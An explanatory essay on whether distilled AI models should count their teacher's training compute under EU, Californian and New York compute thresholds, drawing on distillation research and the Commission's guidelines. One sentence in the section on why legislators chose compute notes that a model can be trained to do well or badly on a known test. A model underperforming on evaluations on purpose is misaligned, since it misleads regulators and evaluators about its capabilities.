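# Should a distilled AI model inherit its teacher's training compute under regulatory thresholds?

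## Compute thresholds and distillation

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that legislators set in law to identify the AI models they want to regulate. If a developer uses more than that amount to train a model, the law either presumes something about the model, such as that it is among the most capable, or directly imposes duties on the developer. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, though laws differ on which operations count.

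Distillation trains one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. A student's own training compute can be far below a threshold even when its teacher's was well above it, so regulators have to decide whether to count any of the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

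### The thresholds in law

The first working threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recounts that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The thresholds that matter today come from the European Union and two American states.

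The EU applies two compute thresholds under its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text, the Commission treats this as an indication that it is a "general-purpose AI model", one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on a large amount of data. Because it is only an indication,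 an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP, while one that can only transcribe speech does not, even at 10^24.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a low compute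 total does not by itself guarantee a distilled model an exemption.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. People disagree about whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

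California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law also singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, aims compliance at the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 and includes a clause on distillation.

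### Why legislators chose compute

The main arguments for using compute are that it can be estimated before training and is easy to check. Developers plan large training runs well in advance and can calculate the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. The law can therefore impose duties, such as securing the model against theft, before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that outsiders can verify the figure. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the model's design or its training data.

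Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developer uses more compute for training. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is imperfect, so that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They want to use it as an initial filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, and tests of each model would determine which safeguards it needs. Capability tests track risk better, but they come after the developer has paid for training. Evaluators also lack standard methods, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known test.

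Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute threshold also keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates leave out staff and earlier experiments and assume an hourly price that they call rather optimistic. According to a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, companies training at 10^26 spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The two figures for 10^26 probably include different expenses, but either would require a large budget.

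Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute will usually get a weaker model, provided the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. Better algorithms do lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they see this as gradual progress across the field rather than evasion. Distillation fits that description poorly, because a developer can apply it to a single model whenever a good teacher is available, and the reduction in compute depends on compute that somebody has already used to train the teacher.

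There is also no agreed definition of training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of data. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pre-training and that later fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute. The second reason is weaker now. The research institute Epoch AI found, in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind, that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The European and Californian laws both count more than pre-training, but they differ on what else to include.

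### Estimating the compute

For a standard language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

C ≈ 6PD

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. A forward pass predicts the next token, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2P operations per token. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, 4P. The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Its examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

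A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate within 30%.

Distillation requires a second formula because the teacher is not being trained. It only runs the forward pass, whether it generates text or scores existing text. This takes about 2PD of compute, where P is the teacher's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it generates or scores. The formula omits the compute for reading prompts and the extra compute for handling very long texts, so the estimate is somewhat low for a teacher that produces pages of reasoning per question.

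### How distillation works

Toner traces distillation to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who intended it for image and speech recognition. Language model developers now use the word for at least three procedures, which differ in what the student is trained on and how much access to the teacher they require.

The original procedure trains the student on logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible output, which for a language model means every token in its vocabulary. The developer feeds a passage to the teacher and records its logits at each position. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

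p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The number τ is called the temperature, and raising it gives unlikely options more probability. The student computes its own probabilities q for the same passage. The training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the mismatch, −Σ p_i log q_i, and the process repeats over the whole dataset.

Distillation gives the student more information per token than ordinary training does. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might assign 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and 2% to "Melbourne", so the student also learns which wrong answers are more plausible. Epoch AI notes that distilling from a strong teacher can yield more capability per unit of the student's compute than standard pre-training.

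To train a student on a teacher's logits, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position. In practice, this means the developer has to run the teacher, so it must either own the teacher or use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a model through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs send requests) return at most the probabilities of a few top tokens, and many return none. The teacher and student also usually have to share a vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities cover different sets of tokens.

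Training on text written by the teacher is cruder and far easier to arrange. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as if people had written them. The student learns only from the tokens the teacher produced, without the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. An ordinary API account is enough, and sometimes even that is unnecessary because other people have published large collections of model outputs. Toner describes creating synthetic training data as one common use of distillation today, while Epoch AI calls it "synthetic data generation" and reserves "knowledge distillation" for work with logits. The difference matters in law because a rule about "distillation" could cover one practice and not the other. Here the word refers to both.

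Training on reasoning traces is a special case of training on text. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer trains the student on both the steps and the answer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the final answer, so the developer can discard traces that led to wrong answers. This method requires a teacher whose traces are visible. Those of an open-weight reasoning model always are, but several companies show API customers only a summary of the trace or hide it.

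A distilled student is a descendant of its teacher by outputs. A model can also be a descendant by weights, if its developer started from an existing model's parameters and continued training. Many students are both, because their developers fine-tune a small open-weight base model on a larger teacher's text.

### Three pools of compute and an invented example

Distillation involves three separate amounts of compute: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Epoch AI distinguishes these for distillation from logits, and they also exist when the student is trained on generated text. A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ.

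A company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of text. The company trains a randomly initialized student model with 8 billion parameters on all of that text and no other data.

| Pool | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Teacher's generation | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
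| Teacher's training | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) | 3.0 × 10^25 |

If only the student's training counts, its total is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Including the compute used to generate its training data raises the total to 8.5 × 10^23, well above that threshold but only about a twelfth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Including the teacher's training as well raises it to 3.1 × 10^25, about three times the systemic-risk threshold. A 30% error in any of these totals would not move it across an EU threshold. None of them reaches the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, because the teacher does not reach it either.

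Under these formulas, generation takes more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student. Here it has fifty times as many, so generation takes about 17 times as much compute. The teacher's training takes more compute than generation unless the teacher generates at least three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which in this case would be 37.5 trillion. If the company had instead had the teacher score 1 trillion existing tokens and trained the student on the logits, the totals would be the same.

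The example's generation compute is towards the high end, since every token the student sees comes from a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, and calls even that a relatively extreme case. A developer who fine-tunes an existing base model on a modest set of traces would use much less. The teacher's training compute also differs from the other two pools because a developer uses it once and any number of students can draw on it.

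### Four candidate rules

Four possible rules differ on whether a distilled model's regulation should depend on its teacher and, if so, whether the teacher's training compute or legal status should count.

- A student-only count includes just the operations that update the student's own parameters, together with the training of any base model from which it starts.
- A generation-inclusive count adds the teacher's work in producing the outputs on which the student trains, and the European Commission's guidelines come closest to this rule.
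- A teacher-inclusive count goes on to add all or part of the compute that trained the teacher.
- Status inheritance dispenses with the addition and regulates the student because the law already regulates its teacher, so that in the EU the 8-billion-parameter student above would fall under the systemic-risk duties along with the model that taught it.

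## The argument for inheritance and the evidence for its premises

The case for counting a teacher's compute rests on three premises:

1. Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability, meaning what a model can do.
2. A distilled student gets part of its capability from its teacher.
3. The student's own training compute therefore understates its capability.

If all three premises are true, it seems to follow that a regulator should add the teacher's compute to the student's. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind come close to this argument in their 2025 critique of compute metrics. They object that current policies typically count only the student's training run and not the teacher's compute, which "largely determines what the student model can learn". But they do not recommend adding it. They think researchers still know too little about how much each use of compute contributes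 to capability, or how the uses interact, to build a reliable measure.

### What the threshold is for

Legislators may want a compute threshold to do at least three things: serve as a proxy for capability, catch only well-resourced developers, and give early warning of new capabilities. The argument for inheritance assumes that they want it to serve as a proxy for capability.

On that assumption, inheritance makes sense. The regulator wants to know what the student can do, regardless of who paid for the computation behind that ability, or when. But compute is a better proxy for some kinds of model than for others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) related the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute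 explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, but 32% across all 809 models. Distilled students are mostly small models some way behind the frontier, where compute is a much weaker guide.

Leaving out a teacher's compute makes a distilled model look weaker than it is, so the error from distillation mostly runs in one direction. Developers know when they have used a teacher, so they could exploit this bias. An opponent of inheritance could say that training compute is too rough a measure to be worth correcting, but a regulator can tolerate random error in a first filter and still want to remove a bias of this kind.

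Training compute also understates capability for reasons other than distillation. In a comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Tools such as web search make a deployed model more capable without using any training compute. A regulator who adjusts the compute count for distillation because it understates capability would have the same reason to adjust it for reasoning training and tools.

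Legislators also want to spare small developers, but inheritance can burden those developers. In the invented example, renting the chips to train the student would cost about $34,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and generating the training text would add about $560,000. Counting the teacher's compute reflects a company's resources fairly well if the company trained both models, because it paid for the teacher too. But a small firm that used another company's open-weight teacher would be put in the same category as a business that has rented more than $21 million worth of chips.

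Defenders of inheritance can answer that a law can test a developer's wealth separately from a model's compute, as California does with its revenue threshold. Such a law could count the teacher's compute to identify capable models and still reserve its heaviest duties for large firms. The EU's presumption of systemic risk has no revenue test, so the conflict remains there.

Early warning matters because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as developers scale models up. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. A student trained to reproduce its teacher's outputs is unlikely to be the first model to show a new ability. Once the teacher's developer has notified the regulator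 and tested the model, a further notice about the student adds little.

There are exceptions. The regulator may never have heard of the teacher, for example because the developer did not offer it in that market. A student can also outperform its teacher at some tasks, or be used much more widely because it is cheap to run. To address wide use, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch a popular student more directly than counting its teacher's compute would.

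### How a student's performance depends on its teacher

Epoch AI illustrates the efficiency of distillation with DistilBERT, a language model from 2019. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Neither model writes text the way current ones do, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

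Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the teacher's contribution more systematically. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. To separate the teacher's effect from the data's, they trained the students only on the teachers' probabilities for the next token, not on the actual token. They then measured each student's loss, which is its error in predicting text.

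They ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they distilled six teachers of different sizes into many students, holding the student's compute fixed while trading parameters against training tokens. In the second, they kept the student fixed and varied how they split a given amount of teacher compute between the teacher's size and its data. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes to cover a wide range.

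The experiments with fixed students bear most directly on inheritance. The teacher's size and the amount of data behind it mattered only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers with the same loss produced about equally good students, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. Busbridge and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

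L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens used to distil it, and L̃_S is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their data, and the resulting formula predicted losses to within about 1%. The last factor shrinks towards zero as the student gets larger and trains for longer, so a student ends up close to its teacher's loss only if it is large and has trained for long.

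The middle factors describe what researchers call the capacity gap. When the teacher improves, L_T falls, but these factors grow because a better teacher is harder for the student to imitate. Past a certain point, the growth outweighs the fall, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to the difference in learning ability between the two models, which depends on more than their sizes.

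Both results make a teacher's compute a less reliable guide to its student's capability. A teacher can reach the same loss with very different amounts of training compute, depending on how its developer balances model size and data. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. If such a model becomes a teacher, a count that includes teacher compute adds all of it to the student's total, even though a teacher with the same loss and less compute would have taught the student just as well. Where the capacity gap applies, extra teacher compute raises this total while lowering the student's performance.

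Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that the capacity gap may matter less in practice. They trained students on reasoning traces for 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, choosing tasks on which the teachers were much better than the students. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed some sign of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that writes short traces with one that writes long ones, only 2 of 10 tasks showed some sign of a gap. Where the two teachers differed a lot in skill, the better teacher's students were at least as good as the other's.

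The stronger teachers helped mainly because they solved more problems, which provided more training examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, but the gap appeared on 8 of 11 tasks, so it looks real even if large differences between teachers tend to outweigh it. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that distillation often lowered the maths scores of students already tuned for maths. In those cases, inheriting the teacher's compute would raise a student's compute total even though distillation had made it worse at maths.

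### When the teacher's cost is included

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training for a student of a given size, and the result depended on which compute they counted toward the student. Their cases match the counting rules above. When they counted only the student's own training, or that plus running the teacher, distillation produced the better model up to a certain compute budget, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training did at least as well. When they also counted the teacher's training toward a single student, ordinary training always did better.

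These results support the premise that a student's own compute understates its capability, but only below the crossover budget, where a distilled student performs like an ordinary model trained with more compute. Adding the teacher's compute to the count overstates the student's capability, because using the combined compute to train a model of the same size directly would have produced a better model.

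The fair figure for a distilled student therefore lies between the two counts, which can be far apart. In the invented example they differ by a factor of more than 600, largely because the teacher is much bigger than the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher that minimized the total compute needed to produce one student was only slightly larger than the student. Companies that own a far larger teacher usually have other uses for it, such as selling access to it, and most of its training compute serves those uses.

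These results may not carry over to regulated models. The study covers distillation from logits during pre-training, while much distillation today works from text. It measures loss on web pages, which is only loosely related to skills such as programming. The models are also small. Even one at the top of the study's ranges for model size and training data, with 12.6 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens, would have used about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/250 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

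### Broad ability or narrow skill

Compute thresholds apply to general-purpose models, so it matters whether a student picks up broad ability or only the skill it trained on. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued for the narrow view in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its style more than its knowledge. However, the base models were much weaker than today's, and the data contained few reasoning traces.

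Later results depend heavily on the training data. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a teacher with 235 billion parameters answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning. They then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks. When trained on general-topic answers with written reasoning, the largest student scored within about five points of the teacher on multiple-choice questions. It trailed by 10 points on general open-ended tasks and by 17 on open-ended mathematics. The scores do not show how much of this performance came from the students' own pre-training, but the transfer was not limited to one subject.

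When the traces covered only mathematics, small students lost general ability. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.6% on general open-ended tasks, compared with 59.8% for one that saw the same problems with answers but no traces. At 14 billion parameters, the difference was under two points. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning carried their gains into other areas much better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the method used to train a student on a teacher's text. The fine-tuned models often got worse at unrelated tasks. Even strong students can have such gaps. In a test of symbolic constraints from *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025), the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled scored below ordinary Qwen models of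 the same size.

The training method also affects what transfers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skills with an artificial task. The facts were entries in random tables that assign an output digit to every pair of input digits, so a model could learn them only by memorising. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order, whereas the student had practised only simple chains. They gave one teacher extra facts and another the extra skill, then used each to train a copy of the same student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

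The skill transferred well. Across four base models, students of the skilled teacher solved an average of 79% of problems with a branching structure they had never seen, compared with less than 1% for students whose teacher lacked the extra skill. Students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13% of simple questions about those facts. The usual objective in this method penalises a student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. Tang and Yang restored much of the factual transfer by instead penalising the student for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours. On real benchmarks, the usual objective raised maths scores by about 6.5 points but did not improve factual recall. A developer can therefore get quite different abilities from the same teacher, with the same training compute, by changing one term in the student's training objective.

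Some recent experiments are more favourable to inheritance. *ActionOPD* (2026) paired each of two teachers with each of two students on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. The students improved in all four pairings, by 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks, including benchmarks outside the training data. The stronger teacher produced better students at both student sizes. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), students also took on their teacher's weaknesses. A science model fine-tuned heavily on one task did very well on that task and badly on others, and so did its students.

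So a student can inherit broad ability from a capable teacher if its developer uses broad data and the student is large enough. A narrow student may still need attention if its one skill is dangerous, but then the regulator needs to identify the skill, and a larger compute total does not help with that.

### Whether teacher compute predicts student capability

Counting only the student's compute can miss a large change in ability. Wani, Page and colleagues estimate in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) that distilling DeepSeek's R1 into Llama 3.1 8B took about 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP, including running the teacher. Training the base model had taken 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so distillation added about 0.1% to the total, while the score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 50%. A compute count would not reflect this change, whether or not it included running the teacher.

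The paper was written by employees of Lenovo, which sells AI hardware. Its headline claim is that producing a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary one, but that comparison leaves out the training of the student's base model. The paper also assumes an average of 750 tokens per example, which is probably low for reasoning traces, though ten times as many tokens would still bring the addition to only about 1%.

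It is less clear that the teacher's compute would fill the gap. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five students separately on each teacher's traces. They ran each of the 55 pairings three times and averaged the scores over four maths benchmarks. The table gives some of the results.

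| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen-3-14B | Student: Qwen-2.5-7B | Student: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |

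The teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 671 billion, and much better than the one with 120 billion. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither a teacher's size nor its own score reliably predicts how well its students will do. It mattered more whether the traces were unfamiliar enough to teach the student something but close enough to its existing patterns for it to follow.

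The choice of student made a bigger difference than the choice of teacher. The gap between the best and worst scores was 14 to 23 points across the 11 teachers for any one student, but 40 to 52 points across the students for any one teacher. Student compute does not fully explain the gaps between students either. Another student, Qwen-3-4B, used about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it trained on the same 36 trillion tokens that Wani and colleagues give for the 8-billion-parameter model in its family. That is only 15% more than Llama-3.1-8B used, yet with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, Qwen-3-4B scored 55.8, about twice Llama's score. Qwen's developers may have included more mathematics in pre-training.

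Supporters of inheritance have two good replies to these results. First, parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, especially because several of the larger teachers use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Second, a small teacher may pass on what it learned from a much larger model. This may be true of the 4-billion-parameter teacher, because Tang and Yang mention Qwen as a model family whose developers use distillation.

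A small teacher can also improve a stronger student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on mathematics with help from a smaller expert model rose from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the expert scored 51.8%. Part of this gain seems to come from better use of knowledge the student already had, and adding the expert's training compute to the student's total would not account well for that part.

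Some indirect evidence supports counting teachers. Mertens and colleagues estimated how efficiently each developer turns compute into test scores, and the highest estimates were for Microsoft and Nvidia, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Both companies have used teachers. According to Epoch AI, a large share of the text Microsoft used to train phi-4 was synthetic text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Busbridge and colleagues list Nvidia's Minitron among the model families that have benefited from distillation. A Minitron model with 4 billion parameters set the efficiency record among major developers in the Mertens data, reaching a modest score with a fiftieth of the compute used by the first model to reach that score. Part of the difference may be compute that Nvidia had already used to train the teacher.

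Mertens and colleagues name teacher models as one possible source of a developer's advantage, but they have no variable for teacher compute, so they cannot separate its effect from that of good data or careful fine-tuning. They also exclude reasoning models, which developers now often use as teachers. To settle the question, researchers would need many students whose teachers' training compute is known. They could then test whether student and teacher compute together predict scores on broad tests better than student compute alone. No published study appears to have done this for models near the legal thresholds. Busbridge and colleagues come closest, but they used small models and measured only loss.

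### Other ways to correct the count

A regulator could accept all three premises and still choose a different remedy. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer has distilled a model. In effect, regulators would multiply the student's compute instead of adding the teacher's. The student in the invented example would then count as at most 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure would probably make the student a general-purpose model in the EU, but it is less than a sixtieth of the total that includes the teacher's compute and far below the systemic-risk threshold.

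The evidence fits a correction of this kind better, because the student's own size and training limit what it can learn from any teacher. A multiplier is also more practical, since a developer can apply it without knowing how much compute went into someone else's model. The specific value of ten is harder to justify. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of compute savings come from experiments not designed to measure them, and the results on reasoning traces suggest that the saving varies a great deal with the student, the data and the task. Epoch AI and its co-authors would prefer to rely less on compute, either by combining it with capability tests or by regulating AI applications and whole organisations.

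## Counting the work done for the student: the European Union's rule

A provider checking its model against the EU's 10^25 threshold must include the compute that the teacher used to produce private training data, but it can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission reached this position in July 2025 by interpreting a provision that does not mention distillation.

### From the Act to the guidelines

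Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model passes the threshold when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The article does not define the cumulative amount, but recital 111 gives some guidance. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret its articles, but they do not impose duties by themselves. Recital 111 extends the count to work that is meant to make the model more capable before its release, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Training text written by a teacher is synthetic data, so the compute used to generate it counts. The recital does not settle whether the teacher's own training counts too.

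In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, first proposed counting everything that forms part of training or feeds directly into it, and leaving out earlier research, small test runs and tools that improve a model only when someone uses it. This April draft had no rule for a teacher's training. One could argue that a teacher's training feeds into the student's, because the synthetic data would not exist without it, or that it is too remote, like the earlier research.

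The European Commission settled the question three months later in Annex A.1 of its guidelines. Paragraph 119 sets out the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. On its own, this rule would include the teacher's training compute, since a student's capabilities partly depend on it, but the next three paragraphs narrow the rule.

Paragraph 120 covers synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The provider must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for data it discarded. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the provider trains on the best 10, the forward passes for all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10.

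Under paragraph 121, a provider that merges or averages the weights (parameters) of existing models, or starts training from existing weights, must include the compute used to train those weights.

Paragraph 122 lists compute that a provider does not need to count, including "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", where a parent model is a teacher. The list also covers generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, testing the model, and training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Failed experiments are excluded too, so a company counts none of the compute used to generate a trial dataset if it discards it all as useless, but counts all of that compute if it discards 90% of the dataset and trains on the rest.

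Under the exclusion for parent models, a company can leave out the teacher's training compute whether it trained the teacher itself or used somebody else's. The Commission adds that the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", probably to cover self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In that case, the model's own pre-training still counts, because it produced the model's weights, but the provider probably does not count it a second time for the model's role as teacher.

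### Weights carry their compute and outputs do not

Under these paragraphs, a descendant by weights inherits all the compute behind those weights, while a descendant by outputs inherits only the compute that produced the outputs. The table gives the count toward the 10^25 threshold for different ways the company in the invented example could make its 8-billion-parameter student from its 400-billion-parameter teacher. The student's own training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP in every case.

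| How the company makes the student | Added to the student's own training (FLOP) | Cumulative total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it from scratch on 1 trillion private tokens from the teacher | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Has the teacher write 10 trillion private tokens and trains on the best tenth | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Trains it from scratch on 1 trillion tokens of publicly accessible teacher text | Nothing | 4.8 × 10^22 |
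| Cuts the teacher down to 8 billion parameters, then trains it on 1 trillion private tokens | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Only the last student exceeds the threshold. It has the same size and training text as the student in the first row but about 36 times the compute, because it began with some of the teacher's weights. The company could argue that only 2% of those weights survive and that it should count only their share of the teacher's training compute. The guidelines do not address this argument, but counting the whole training run seems the safer reading, because the developer trained all the weights together and there is no obvious way to divide the run among them.

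Discarded data can matter almost as much. If the company kept less than about 8% of the teacher's output, the student in the second row would pass 10^25 even without counting any of the teacher's training compute. That student is close enough to the threshold that an error within the 30% the Commission tolerates could hide the fact that it had crossed.

Separating weights from outputs makes some technical sense. Copied weights contain whatever their developer's compute put into them, whereas a student that starts from scratch has to learn it again, within the limits of its own size and training. But the distinction is less clear in practice than in law, since a heavily pruned model also loses much of what the original could do and needs retraining.

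In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that AI regulation should not favour one technical or organisational arrangement over another unless a higher goal, such as accountability, clearly justifies it. By that standard, the Commission's distinction needs a better defence than it has had, because a company choosing between pruning its teacher and distilling from scratch now has a regulatory reason to distil. Meyers and colleagues wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, as part of a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, though the centre says the companies bear no responsibility for the contents.

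### A narrower count at 10^23

The lower threshold, 10^23, uses a different count from the 10^25 threshold, which includes the compute used to generate training data. For models without systemic risk, paragraph 118 defines training compute as "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". A teacher that writes text produces data but does not update the student's parameters, so on the natural reading the provider leaves out the teacher's compute.

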